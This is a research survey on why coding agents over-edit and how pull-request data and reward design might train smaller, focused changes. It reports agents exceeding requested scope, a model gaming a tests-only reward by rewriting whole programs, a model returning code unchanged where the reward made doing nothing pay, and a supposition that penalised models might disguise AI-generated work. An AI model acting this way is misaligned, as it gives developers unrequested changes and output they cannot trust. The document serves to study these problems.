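One reviewer, for example, asked for a minimum and maximum length on a list of IDs. The rule based on this comment added an explanation about work that grows with the number of items. Two months later, Kleene used that explanation to object to a notification inside a loop. The addition may well have improved the rule, but a team relying on it would be enforcing more than its reviewer asked for.

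To see what the extra text contributed, Asada and colleagues wrote 20 code changes around five rules. Claude Opus 5 reviewed each change with no guidance, with the original comments, or with the extracted rule.

| Guidance | Problems fully reported | Forbidden requests when the rule didn't apply | Forbidden requests when an exception applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 10 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
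| Original comments | 8 of 10 | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Extracted rule | 10 of 10 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Models that saw only the original comments found problems nearly as well as models that saw the rule, and the difference could be due to chance. They seem to have done worse where an exception applied, but the exceptions came from the rules, so these models may never have read them.

A scope rule would depend heavily on its exceptions. For example, "Leave refactoring out of bug fixes" has to allow for refactoring that the fix requires. Before putting a rule into use, Kleene checked that the reviewer would comment on suitable examples, but didn't check that it would leave unsuitable ones alone. A scope rule could therefore pass and still lead the reviewer to object to necessary edits.

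*Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (2026) presents RepoNorm, a system that prepares a project's norms before the agent writing the code receives a task. It also includes 121 coding tasks with automatic checks for compliance with such norms. One norm it mentions is that code changes to Jinja, a Python library, need a changelog entry. A program can easily detect a missing entry, but it is much harder to check automatically that every edit was needed.

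### Excess that nobody mentions

Reviewers comment on only some of the changes they receive. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) reports that 79.27% of the agent pull requests in AIDev, and 49.01% of those in a second collection, merged without any outside comment or review. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports that 288 of 364 merged agent pull requests checked manually (79.1%) had no feedback followed by revision and no edits by a reviewer. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding that 61.4% of agent pull requests had no record of human review.

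Farrag found that 30% of agent pull requests received an inline review thread, the same share as for human pull requests.

These figures measure different things, but they all mean that a lack of comments is a poor label for whether an edit was acceptable. Perhaps nobody read the unnecessary edit, or someone saw it and decided it wasn't worth an argument. A trainer who treated every edit without a comment as acceptable would teach the agent to make more unnecessary edits. Reviewers are probably also more likely to complain about an 89-file change than about ten extra lines, so the collected objections may over-represent extreme cases.

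Feedback is also unevenly spread across products. In the manual check, feedback followed by revision or edits by a reviewer appeared in 29 of 49 merged pull requests by GitHub Copilot and 25 of 107 by Devin, but in only one of 167 by OpenAI's Codex. Lessons from these records would mostly be about Copilot and Devin, though Codex wrote nearly half of the sample.

Many objections to scope come before there is a pull request. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed developers who work with coding agents, and 57% reported watching the agent's output and stepping in when needed. As a reason for intervening, 51% reported that the agent had changed more than they requested. Those corrections would be in the developer's session with the agent, not in the project's review history. A company that runs a coding agent may therefore have better data on scope than anyone can collect from GitHub,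 if users let it use their sessions.

### Comments that make a change larger

Most of the common themes in review comments concern work the author still has to do, such as fixing the logic or adding documentation. If a trainer paired every first version with its revision and marked the revision as better, many pairs would probably favour the longer diff, and the model could learn that reviewers like additions. Those pairs may be useful for teaching correctness, but the trainer should keep them separate from the pairs about scope. When a reviewer's request widens the task, the trainer should add it to the task description in the record.

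Automated reviewers add to the problem because they can easily raise possibilities. *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) tested a system with three agents: one writes the code, another reviews it and a third criticises the review. One task was to add an option for header rows when Astropy, a Python astronomy library, writes tables in a certain text format. An agent working alone wrote a 24-line fix that passed the tests.

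With the review system, the patch grew to 32 lines and failed. During planning, the reviewer asked what would happen if a user called `read()` separately. The critic didn't reject the question as out of scope, and the coding agent added a `read()` method in response. The agent also removed an existing setting for where the table's data begins. Qiu and Gill judged that the issue required neither edit.

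The reviewer's question was reasonable, since people who write a table may want to read it back. A human author could have answered it without changing the code, or opened a separate issue. The coding agent immediately edited the code instead. If a dataset recorded only the comment and the revision, this exchange would look like a successful review.

Review by agents can also make a patch smaller. In a task from the plotting library Matplotlib, a single agent wrote a 45-line patch that restored some settings after another function had erased them. The critic led the three-agent system to the function that was erasing them, and its patch of about 20 lines was the only one that passed. The three-agent system solved 75.2% of 500 tasks, compared with 71.6% for the single agent, but used about 4.5 times as much text.

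Qiu and Gill suggest adding a critic that checks scope, but they haven't tested one. For a related set of programming exercises, they had instructed the critic to check whether the reported bugs were real and whether the reviewer had missed any. A suggestion can pass both checks and still belong in another pull request. The 1,763 CodeRabbit suggestions that developers rejected as out of scope would be a good first test for a critic that also checks scope.

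## Merged and rejected pull requests as training labels

Useful review comments are scarce, but every closed pull request has an outcome. AIDev alone contains 930,292 agent pull requests, according to *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*. A trainer could label the merged ones good and the rejected ones bad without reading any comments. But a model would learn little about scope from these labels, because maintainers seldom say they are rejecting a pull request for doing too much, and they merge many changes that have several purposes. Merged changes are more useful as examples to imitate, especially if the trainer first removes edits that the task didn't need.

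### Why maintainers reject agents' pull requests

Several teams have read rejected pull requests and assigned each one a reason. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 567 pull requests that developers had made with Claude Code in early 2025, and 567 that the same developers had made without it. Maintainers merged 83.8% of the pull requests made with Claude Code and 91.0% of those made without it.

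Of the 92 rejected Claude Code pull requests, three (3.3%) were too large to review. One of them was closed with a request for "smaller, more focused PRs". The most common known reason, at 12.0%, was that someone had already solved the problem another way. In 59 cases (64.1%), nobody gave a reason.

Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, extended these categories to 109 rejected pull requests from each of five agents (Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) and 109 from humans. Eight of the 545 agent pull requests (1.5%) were rejected as too large, seven of them from Claude Code. None of the human ones were, so the researchers list size among the reasons found only with agents. But if rejected human pull requests had the same 1.5% rate, a sample of 109 would still have about a one in five chance of containing none.

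*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* has no separate category for size. In its sample of 600 rejected pull requests, the largest groups were 228 that no person had meaningfully reviewed, 142 duplicates and 99 that failed the project's automated checks. The researchers filed one reviewer's comment, "This is a LOT to review, would really prefer smaller granular PRs", under unwanted features.

*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* attributes only 126 of 353 rejections (35.7%) to a clear failure by the agent. Another 110 (31.2%) resulted from workflow issues, such as duplicates and inactivity, and 117 (33.1%) had no visible reason. Even the agent failures provide little evidence about scope, because the researchers identified them mainly by failed checks and by comments that the code didn't work.

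Complaints about scope should be easiest to find among bug fixes, where the task is usually narrow. Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (2026), in *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, examined 306 rejected fixes and identified 14 reasons for rejection, none of which was size or scope. They found no clear reason for 151 of the rejections. Yet the patches were fairly large for bug fixes, with a median of 103 changed lines among those rejected for a faulty implementation.

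*When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* comes closest to having a category for scope. It places four of 30 unmerged pull requests in a leftover group for scope, style or stalled discussion.

| Rejected pull requests | No reason found | Size or scope |
|---|---|---|
| 92 by Claude Code | 64.1% | 3.3% too large |
| 545 by five agents | 69.0% | 1.5% too large |
| 109 by people | 62.4% | None too large |
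| 600 by five agents | 38% had no meaningful review | No category |
| 353 by five agents | 33.1% | No category |
| 306 bug fixes by four agents | 49.3% | No category |

The share of rejections without a stated reason varies partly because the samples differ. The researchers who studied the 353 rejections, for example, first tried to exclude pull requests without human comments.

Going by the first two rows, a trainer who collected 1,000 rejected agent pull requests would find about 15 to 33 explicit complaints about size. These figures may be too low, since the researchers usually recorded only one main reason per pull request, so a change that was both oversized and a duplicate could be counted only as a duplicate. Leaving out the rejections without feedback raises the share to about 9% in the Claude Code sample and 5% in the five-agent sample. Oversized changes may be more common among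 the rejections without feedback, because a maintainer faced with thousands of lines might close the pull request without comment, but nobody has measured this.

Some rejections involve no judgement of the code. Devin can close its own pull requests after seven days without activity, and inactivity accounted for 32.1% of its rejections in the five-agent sample. Other pull requests were experiments that their authors never meant to merge. Labelling all of these as bad would penalise the model for code that nobody had assessed.

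Nakashima and colleagues tested simple rules for filtering out rejections without feedback. One rule flags pull requests that their author closed within seven days, and another flags those closed within 45 days by someone who left no comment. The second rule had a precision of 73%, averaged over rejections with and without feedback, so a trainer using it would still misclassify many rejections. Even perfect filtering would leave few rejections that were about scope.

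### Pull requests that maintainers called slop

Maintainers might say more about a pull request's faults when they are annoyed enough to label it "AI slop", a disparaging name for low-value material made with generative AI. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular GitHub projects for pull requests with "slop" or a similar term in their title or labels. They found such pull requests in 76 projects and annotated 1,779 of them by hand, recording every reason a maintainer or bot gave.

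Maintainers criticised the size of 37 pull requests and called 92 pointless. At most 129 pull requests, or about 7%, received either criticism, since some may have received both. Even fewer are useful for training an agent to trim its changes, because the 37 include changes that were too small, and "pointless" usually applied to a whole pull request, such as one that only reformatted code. An agent could learn from such a rejection not to take on the task, but not which lines to leave out of a useful fix.

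Two other categories probably include some pull requests that resemble the defensive code in celestia-core or a tangled change. In 46 cases, the pull request guarded against a fault that never occurs in practice or added a feature that nobody had discussed. In another 49, its edits didn't fit together or didn't match its description. Including both categories raises the upper limit to 224 pull requests, or about 13%.

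Maintainers gave no reason for 439 pull requests, about a quarter of the total, although the researchers describe these as a majority. Most came from two projects, Transformers, an AI library, and Click, a Python library for building command-line programs. These projects supplied 42% of the sample. Without them, the unexplained share falls to about 10%, and the share that maintainers criticised for size or called pointless rises to at most about 10%. Silence in two projects therefore does not fully explain the low rate of scope complaints.

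Many of the other reasons for rejection would make poor training labels for a coding agent. Maintainers cited a breach of the project's AI policy in 141 cases and the contributor's profile in 82. In another 117, their only stated reason was that the work looked AI-generated. A shorter patch wouldn't have prevented these rejections, so a model penalised for them might learn to disguise its work instead.

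The slop pull requests were not unusually large either. The median pull request in the sample added 33 lines, deleted two and touched two files. Raskin and colleagues compare this with a study of 166,884 pull requests from before AI coding tools, where the median was also two files. Maintainers merged about 85% of those older pull requests but less than 1% of the slop.

### How consistently maintainers decide

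A maintainer's approval is also a noisy signal. The maintainers in METR's study reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had previously merged, and approved 68% of them. With so few patches, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%.

The disagreement was often about details. The maintainers rated around 85% of the human patches as at least four fifths of the way to being ready to merge. They could only approve a patch or request changes, so a request for changes didn't mean they would have discarded the work. They also couldn't run the projects' usual automated checks, and some projects may have raised their standards since the patches were first merged.

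Even so, inconsistency on this scale would weaken the training signal from preference pairs built from merge decisions. Suppose reviewers approve 68% of focused patches and 50% of bloated ones (the 50% is invented), and a trainer pairs one of each. The trainer can use a pair only if the outcomes differ. Reviewers would approve only the focused patch in 34% of pairs (0.68 × 0.50) and only the bloated one in 16% (0.32 × 0.50), so nearly a third of the usable pairs would train the model to prefer the bloated patch.

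METR's results also leave out some of the excess reviewers would normally see. The researchers deleted stray debugging files from the agents' patches before review, and they told the maintainers not to object to missing tests. GPT-5 did markedly worse on code quality than the Claude models in the study, and it had the largest excess among the ten models compared earlier on the function benchmark. These results may be related, though METR's quality category covers more than excess code.

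### Who submits a change, and where

With enough data, random disagreement between reviewers would largely average out, but the influence of who submitted a change and which project received it would remain.

*Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* used 64 characteristics to predict whether a pull request would merge. Facts about the submitter accounted for 69% of the model's explanatory power for human pull requests and 76% for agent pull requests. The size of the change and facts about its commits accounted for only about 4% in each case.

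The most important fact about the submitter was whether the same account opened and merged the pull request. The same account did both for 77.5% of merged agent pull requests and 57.6% of merged human ones. In those cases, the label shows only that developers accepted their own work or that of an agent they had started. The real effect may be smaller than the model's estimate, because the researchers counted pull requests that were still open as unmerged.

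Many of these merges can't have involved careful review. In *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, 9.6% of agent pull requests and 2.9% of human ones merged within two minutes with no recorded review or comment. Differences between projects also accounted for about 27% of the variation in whether agent pull requests were rejected, compared with 13% for human ones in the same projects.

Projects that have merged many of an agent's pull requests are more likely to merge its later ones. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines pull requests in which agents tried to make programs faster. Projects merged 37% of these when they had never received a pull request from that agent before, 31% when they had received some but merged none, and 70% when they had already merged at least 20. No measured property of the fix itself made as much difference.

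Such a project may accept pull requests more readily, or its developers may have learned which jobs to give the agent. Either way, a model trained on these labels could learn to recognise projects like this instead of good patches.

The same research suggests that labels might be more informative in projects that decided case by case. In those projects, the share of a fix's changed lines that were deletions was strongly related to acceptance, while in projects that rarely merged agents' work it was unrelated. A trainer could therefore use the case-by-case projects, compare pull requests only within the same project, and exclude any that their own submitters merged. This would discard most merged agent pull requests, but the remaining decisions would be more likely to reflect the code.

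The trainer should also check which version the maintainer accepted. Watanabe and colleagues found that 45.1% of merged Claude Code pull requests, and 41.5% of the human ones, had further commits after the first. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* reports that reviewers added their own commits to 28 of 364 sampled pull requests before merging them. Labelling the agent's first attempt as good in those cases would reward the agent for other people's corrections.

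Even careful reviewers accept changes with several purposes. Watanabe and colleagues classified a sample of merged pull requests and found more than one purpose in 39.9% of those written with Claude Code and 12.2% of those written by humans. These aren't rates of tangling, because the most common combinations in the Claude Code group were tests with a new feature, a refactoring or a fix, and guidelines often ask for tests. But the "merged" label is the same whether the second purpose was a useful test or an unrelated clean-up.

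### Merged changes as examples to imitate

A merged change can still show a model how to do a task, even if the decision to merge it reveals little. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing*, turned public pull requests into a training set called Clean-PR. (They are a different team from Zhu, Lim and Kan, who measured over-editing.)

The researchers began with 16.4 million pull requests and removed those that were unmerged, came from bots or changed no source code in 12 chosen programming languages. After further checks, about 3.05 million remained. They then dropped pull requests that changed more than five source files, applied limits on format and length, and took at most 2,000 from any one project. The final set contains 2.02 million changes, which modify an average of 1.7 files.

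The researchers converted each change into search-and-replace blocks. Each block pairs a piece of the old code, just long enough to identify its location, with the code that replaces it. They kept an example only if applying its blocks reproduced the merged code exactly. They call the search blocks minimal, but the term refers only to how they store an edit. An example still includes any unnecessary changes the developer made, such as renaming an unrelated variable.

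They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model, on these changes and then on worked examples of finding and fixing bugs. It solved 30.6% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. The same model solved 17.6% without the pull request stage, and 20.4% when that stage used a similar amount of pull request data prepared more conventionally. All three rates are far below those of current models, but the comparison shows that well-prepared merged changes can teach a model to fix real issues. The researchers measured whether the patches worked and whether the model found the right lines, but not whether it made fewer unneeded edits.

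### What tangled examples teach

Many of the examples probably contain unneeded edits. If they resemble the Java bug fixes that Herbold and colleagues labelled, 12% to 35% of them, or about 240,000 to 700,000, include some refactoring or unrelated improvement. This estimate is rough, because many pull requests aren't bug fixes and the five-file limit will have removed some of the most sprawling changes.

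In the program that reads dates and gets the month wrong, a developer changes one line to fix the month and also corrects the spelling of `recieved` on two others. The issue mentions only the month. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to produce all three edits in response to that issue, because nothing marks the spelling corrections as optional. It can't predict exactly what a particular developer will tidy up, but over many examples it can learn that fixes often come with some tidying.

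Tangled changes in the training data probably explain only part of agents' over-editing. In Zhu, Lim and Kan's benchmark, models mostly added input checks or solved the task again in their own way. These edits don't closely resemble the small refactorings and improvements found in human bug fixes, so they may have another source, and removing tangled changes might not get rid of them.

Reinforcement learning can also use merged changes. A simple rule rewards the model according to how closely its patch resembles the one developers merged. Researchers have trained versions of Llama 3, another open-weight model, this way.

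The effect on scope depends on what the merged patch contains. A simplified score could double the number of matching changed lines and divide by the total number of changed lines in both patches. For the date program, it would give these results:

| Model's patch | Merged patch contains only the fix | Merged patch also corrects the spelling |
|---|---|---|
| The fix alone | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| The fix and both spelling corrections | 0.50 | 1.00 |
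| The fix and five lines of input checks | 0.29 | 0.22 |

The patch with input checks scores worst in both columns, so this reward improves on one based only on tests. But if the developer tidied up the spelling, a model that leaves it alone loses half its reward.

How much this matters depends on how predictable the tidying is. Let p be the probability that the merged patch includes the spelling corrections. The fix alone then gets an average reward of 1 − 0.5p, and the fix with the corrections gets 0.5 + 0.5p, so the fix alone does better whenever p is below one half. Any particular clean-up is likely to be rarer than that, so a model that maximises this reward should usually leave it out, even though some of the human patches are tangled. Supervised fine-tuning offers less protection, because a model trained to imitate a mixture of habits will sometimes reproduce the less common ones.

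A model trained on this reward would still learn unnecessary edits that developers make routinely, such as reformatting every file they touch. A correct one-line fix that differs from the developer's would also score zero, the same as a useless patch. Combining the similarity score with tests would help distinguish the two.

### Removing unrelated edits before training

The easiest filter is a limit on size, such as Clean-PR's maximum of five source files. It removes sprawling changes but also focused ones that have to touch many files. The three-line date patch would pass, even though two of its lines are unrelated to the issue.

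Separating the edits within a change is harder. Goel and colleagues' block test could identify candidates for deletion, but it would also flag useful code that no test covers. Similarly, some of the lines a refactoring detector marks are part of the fix.

It might be safer to use such tools to find suspicious changes and leave out the whole example, since cutting individual lines could break the fix. Millions of pull requests are available, so a trainer can lose some good ones and still have enough. The trainer could use the lines that Herbold and colleagues labelled by hand to measure how many tangled changes the filter catches and how many focused ones it wrongly discards. People disagreed about a fair number of those lines, so no filter could match the labels perfectly.

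Developers often write only a short summary and a reference to an issue in a pull request, so Zhu, Chen and colleagues added the text of the linked issue to each example. In a test on Python data, this raised the share of SWE-bench Verified issues that the model solved from 25.7% to 27.8%. A filter can also compare the edits with the issue text.

The developer's own description is also worth keeping. If it reads "Fix the month and correct some spelling", a model that makes both changes is following instructions. The same patch teaches the model to exceed the task if the trainer shows it only the issue. A trainer can therefore keep some tangled changes by making sure the description covers everything in the patch.

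Zhu, Chen and colleagues also tried to teach a model restraint directly. They collected files and pieces of code that another model had wrongly selected for editing, mixed them with correct ones, and trained the model to answer "No changes needed" for the wrong files and to edit only the relevant code. This raised the share of issues it solved from 27.4% to 30.6%, and it found the right lines slightly more often.

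That training addresses edits in the wrong place. It might have stopped an agent from editing some of the 89 files in the balatro-rs change, but it wouldn't necessarily have prevented GPT-5.4's 60-line insertion, which was inside the function that needed fixing.

Filters can also teach a model too narrow a version of the task. When the researchers trained the model to find the relevant files, they removed documentation and other text files from the correct answers so that it would concentrate on code. An agent that learned to ignore documentation might leave out the update that the Rails maintainers expect with a change in behaviour.

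## Training models to make smaller edits

Merged pull requests rarely show how small a fix could have been, so researchers who train models to make smaller edits usually insert the bugs themselves. Zhu and colleagues, who devised excess edit distance, compared four training methods using inserted bugs. Reinforcement learning worked best, although its reward can be lower for a working fix than for a broken one.

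### Familiar and unfamiliar faults

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on 4,141 Python programs from the DeepCoder collection. They planted one to ten faults in each program, using the same 14 kinds as in their benchmark, and discarded any program that still passed its tests. They tested the trained models on 400 programs with these kinds of fault, and also on 20 kinds absent from the training data, such as `any` in place of `all` or `break` in place of `continue`.

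The study tested supervised fine-tuning on the minimal repairs, training on preference pairs, reinforcement learning and rejection sampling. In rejection sampling, the model wrote eight repairs for each program and was then trained on the three smallest that passed.

| Method | Correct, familiar faults | Excess | Correct, unfamiliar faults | Excess | General coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 93.2% | 0.002 | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
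| Rejection sampling | 78.2% | 0.100 | 78.0% | 0.107 | 25.7% |
| Preference pairs | 75.2% | 0.021 | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 0.046 | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

The last column is the score on LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems on which the untrained model scored 32.6%.

After supervised fine-tuning, the model repaired nearly all the programs with familiar faults but failed on more than half of those with unfamiliar ones. The tiny amount of excess editing reported for the unfamiliar faults is misleading because it covers only the repairs that passed. Fine-tuning also cut the model's general coding score by nearly half.

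This is probably because every example answer reversed one or more of the same 14 kinds of fault. A model can do well on such examples by looking for a suspicious comparison, index or constant and changing it back, without working out what the program should do. This doesn't help when the fault is a misplaced `any`. Zhu and colleagues describe this as overfitting to the faults in the training data, and cite earlier work in which supervised fine-tuning led models to memorise their examples, while reinforcement learning led them to generalise.

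The rejection-sampling result suggests that which answers a model is trained on matters more than whether the training is supervised. That model also learned by imitation, but from its own repairs, and it did equally well on both sets of faults. Reinforcement learning also uses answers the model already gives, making some of them more likely. This probably disturbs the rest of the model's knowledge less than training it to imitate somebody else's answers.

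On unfamiliar faults, the model trained on preference pairs was correct slightly more often than the one trained by reinforcement learning, by two programs in 400. But the excess in its edits rose from 0.021 on familiar faults to 0.092 on unfamiliar ones, while the excess in the other model's edits hardly changed.

The main comparison does not include an untrained model for repair, but the researchers included one when they repeated the training and tests with exactly one fault per program. That model repaired 74.5% of programs with an excess of 0.089. After reinforcement learning, it repaired 75.3% with an excess of 0.024. Reinforcement learning therefore made the repairs smaller but barely raised the success rate. Preference training reduced the excess further, to 0.013, but the success rate fell to 64.0%.

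Reinforcement learning had 16 attempts per program to learn from, while the two methods that used the model's own repairs had eight, so the researchers also ran reinforcement learning with eight. The resulting model still repaired 76.3% of the programs with unfamiliar faults, with an excess of 0.030. They also got nearly the full benefit by training only an adapter, a small add-on that leaves the model's original weights unchanged. They conclude that minimal editing is closer to a preference than to a new skill. If so, a model that over-edits can already make small repairs, and training only has to make it favor them.

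### A correct repair that scores worse than a failure

The reward formula is short:

- A repair that passes the tests earns 0.1 minus its excess edit distance.
- A repair that fails, or that Python cannot read, earns −0.2.

A minimal repair therefore scores 0.1. The earlier 40-token rewrite of a one-token fault had an excess of 0.48, so it scores 0.1 − 0.48 = −0.38, which is worse than failing. A repair with an excess of 0.3 scores the same as a failure.

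Training compares each attempt's reward with the group's average, so what the model learns from one attempt also depends on the others. Suppose 15 of the 16 attempts fail and one passes with an excess of 0.48. The average reward is about −0.21. The failures score slightly above that and the only working repair scores 0.17 below it, so training makes the working repair less likely.

The formula can also favour a small edit that will probably fail over a larger one that is certain to work. If a minimal-looking edit works with probability *p*, its expected reward is 0.1*p* − 0.2(1 − *p*), or 0.3*p* − 0.2. A rewrite that is certain to work but has an excess of 0.2, equivalent to about 25 unneeded tokens in a 100-token function, earns −0.1. The small edit has the higher expected reward whenever *p* is above one third, but few maintainers would accept an almost two-thirds chance of failure to avoid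 reading 25 tokens.

This did not visibly lower the success rate in the one-fault comparison. Most of the model's repairs were probably well below the 0.3 limit to begin with. The same reward could be riskier for a model that makes larger edits. GPT-5's working repairs had an average excess of 0.44 in the function benchmark, so a typical repair would receive −0.34, and early training would push the model away from many of its correct answers.

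Zhu and colleagues tested other versions of the reward on unfamiliar faults:

| Reward | Correct | Excess | Added cognitive complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing tests only | 73.5% | 0.189 | 0.68 |
| Edit size only | 77.5% | 0.070 | 0.28 |
| Edit size and cognitive complexity | 77.0% | 0.151 | 0.77 |
| Passing tests and edit size | 78.2% | 0.050 | 0.19 |

Rewarding edit size alone worked nearly as well as the full reward. The researchers attribute this to their data, in which the correct repair is also minimal. In a real project, the smallest possible edit is to change nothing, so this result doesn't justify dropping the tests. Including a complexity score in the reward produced the most complex repairs, perhaps because the score is too coarse for one-line fixes.

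The researchers tested whether the models also make smaller edits when fixing real bugs, using Defects4J, a collection of faults that developers fixed in Java projects. They chose bugs whose fix is inside a single method. The 4-billion-parameter model repaired 7.4% of them before reinforcement learning and 7.0% after, while its average repair shrank from 51.9 token edits to 35.3. A 14-billion-parameter model went from 14.9% to 14.5%, and from 40.3 edits to 34.5. Both models therefore made smaller edits after training, even though the test used a different programming language and real rather than planted faults. However, the averages cover only the few bugs each model could fix, and these may not be the same bugs before and after training.

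### Keeping correctness ahead of size

Training a model only to pass tests can make over-editing worse. In *QiMeng-PRepair*, Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewarded a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model only for correct repairs in Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. Its success rate rose from 57.4% to 68.4%, but the share of attempts that passed without changing more lines than the reference repair fell from 36.7% to 8.5%. The model had apparently learned to pass tests by rewriting most of a program.

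Their method, PRepair, adds a size penalty that can't outweigh correctness. A failed repair earns 0. A working repair earns 1, minus up to 0.05 if it is large compared with the model's other working repairs of the same program. The penalty applies only when at least 80% of the attempts at that program pass, so the model has to become reliable at a task before size counts. The 40-token rewrite that earns −0.38 under the other formula would earn at least 0.95 under PRepair.

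| Training of the 7-billion-parameter model | Python: correct | Python: correct and no larger than the reference | Verilog: correct | Verilog: correct and no larger than the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 60.7% | 57.4% | 36.7% |
| Correctness only | 89.8% | 47.4% | 68.4% | 8.5% |
| PRepair | 91.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% | 68.1% |

In one Python task, a function rounded numbers ending in .5 the wrong way. The model trained on correctness alone rewrote the function and introduced new errors. The PRepair model only swapped the two calls that rounded up and down.

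PRepair's penalty of at most 0.05 probably has such a large effect because of the learning algorithm, GRPO, which in its usual form divides the differences between attempts' scores by the spread of those scores. If every attempt is correct, the scores differ only because of the size penalty, and the division magnifies that difference. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, left the division out because it gave too much weight to trivial differences between equally correct answers, according to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). A penalty as small as PRepair's may therefore do very little in a system like Cursor's.

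The 80% threshold seems to matter less than the size of the penalty. When Ke and colleagues applied the same 0.05 penalty to every working repair, the Python model was correct 90.7% of the time, compared with 91.2% with the threshold. Keeping the threshold but raising the penalty to 0.25 lowered accuracy to 88.8% without making the repairs smaller.

PRepair also doesn't require a known minimal repair during training, because it compares the model's attempts with each other. That would make it easier to use on real issues, which come with tests but no guaranteed smallest fix. But if all the attempts in a group are bloated, the least bloated one still gets the best score.

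However, the faults in the experiment were artificial. The model made 32 faulty versions of each correct program, and the researchers kept the four that differed most from one another. Language models also inserted the faults in the Verilog test set, using programs from the same collection as the training data, so the large improvement on Verilog may partly reflect practice on similar faults. People inserted the faults in the Python test set.

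### Using the developer's edit as a yardstick

*CROCODIL* (Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when one model edits code that another model wrote, using tasks from merged pull requests to Rust projects. Four open-weight models made larger edits to other models' code than to their own in 14 of 16 comparisons, seven of them statistically significant. Developers who switch between coding assistants may therefore get needlessly larger diffs.

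To create the tasks, the researchers had a model reimplement each function as it stood before the pull request, then asked the model in training to make the developer's change. The reward multiplies two scores. The execution score gives 0.2 for code that builds, up to 0.4 for still passing the tests it passed before, and up to 0.4 for passing the tests that require the new behaviour. The similarity score is

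1 / (1 + 0.33 × *D*(model) / *D*(developer)),

where *D* is the number of changed characters plus one, multiplied by the number of changed lines plus one.

An edit that passes everything and is as large as the developer's gets a reward of 1 / 1.33, or 0.75. If *D* is twice the developer's, the reward falls to 0.60. *D* multiplies characters by lines, so it doubles when both grow by only about 40%. If the model changes nothing, its similarity score is almost 1, and if the old code still builds and passes its old tests, the execution score is 0.6. The model then gets about the same reward for doing nothing as for a fully correct edit with 40% more characters and lines than the developer's.

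The trained model returned the function unchanged in 19.94% of tasks. This often earned it no reward, since the unchanged function compiled in only 19% to 37% of those cases, depending on which model had written it. Zhong and colleagues regard making no change as reasonable caution when the model doesn't know how to make the edit. An unchanged function is easier to review than a bad guess, but the user would still have to make the change they asked for.

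They trained OLMo 3 7B, which made the largest edits of the five models they compared, on 355 tasks. They scored edit size on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 is the smallest edit any of the tested models made on a task and 1 is the largest. On code written by Qwen3.5, OLMo's average score fell from 0.54 to 0.20 after training. On tasks it solved both before and after training, the average fell only from 0.31 to 0.22, so much of the overall drop came from tasks the model failed before training, after training, or both. The share of tasks in which every test passed rose from 16.9% to 19.1% on Qwen3.5's code but fell from 24.1% to 20.3% on OLMo's own code.

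Two examples show what the model gained and lost from training. In one, the task was to add a case for a new type of processor. The untrained model also invented a data type with invalid syntax, and the program didn't build. The trained model added only the case. In the other, a type called `LexError` had been renamed `Reject`, and a function needed to use the new name. The untrained model replaced the name, but the trained model kept the old one and made an unrelated change.

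Using the developer's edit only as a baseline, instead of rewarding similarity to the merged patch, avoids penalizing a model for leaving out the developer's unrelated edits. In the earlier example of the program that gets the month wrong, if the developer also corrected the spelling of `recieved`, a model that leaves it alone loses half its reward under the similarity method. Under CROCODIL it loses nothing, because it doesn't have to make the same edits. But the developer's tidying raises *D*(developer), so the model can add other unneeded lines with a smaller penalty.

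### Weighting the code that should stay the same

Supervised fine-tuning can also teach a model to make smaller edits if the training distinguishes the code to keep from the code to change. Ordinary fine-tuning penalizes a wrong prediction equally whether the token belongs to the fix or to the code around it. In *PAFT*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026) matched each faulty program to its corrected version and doubled the weight of every token that appears in both, so that training penalizes the model more for altering code that should have stayed the same. They also ordered the training examples from small corrections to large ones.

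In one Defects4J bug, a loop stopped at the first option that didn't apply, when it should have skipped that option and continued. Before fine-tuning, the model rewrote the condition, moved a line and failed the tests. After ordinary fine-tuning, it fixed the bug but also added a check for empty values. With PAFT, it only changed `break` to `continue`.

On Defects4J as a whole, PAFT raised DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B's success rate from 6.1% with ordinary fine-tuning to 10.1%, and reduced the average repair from 93.5 changed characters to 80.7. Some of the gain in success came from other parts of the training method. With everything else the same, the extra weight raised success from 8.3% to 10.1% and cut the average edit from 111.2 characters to 80.7. Quadrupling the weight instead of doubling it lowered success to 8.2%, which the researchers attribute to the model copying code it should have changed.

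These results complicate the case against supervised fine-tuning, because Yang and colleagues' models did not collapse on unfamiliar bugs even when trained that way. Their 1,535 training examples paired faulty solutions to programming problems with corrected ones. The corrections ranged from 1 to 119 lines, so the models couldn't rely on learning to reverse 14 kinds of fault. They also trained adapters rather than the whole model, which may have limited any loss of performance. A team with thousands of varied corrections from code review might do well with this simpler method, as long as the corrected versions contain no unrelated edits.

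### Code that models should have deleted

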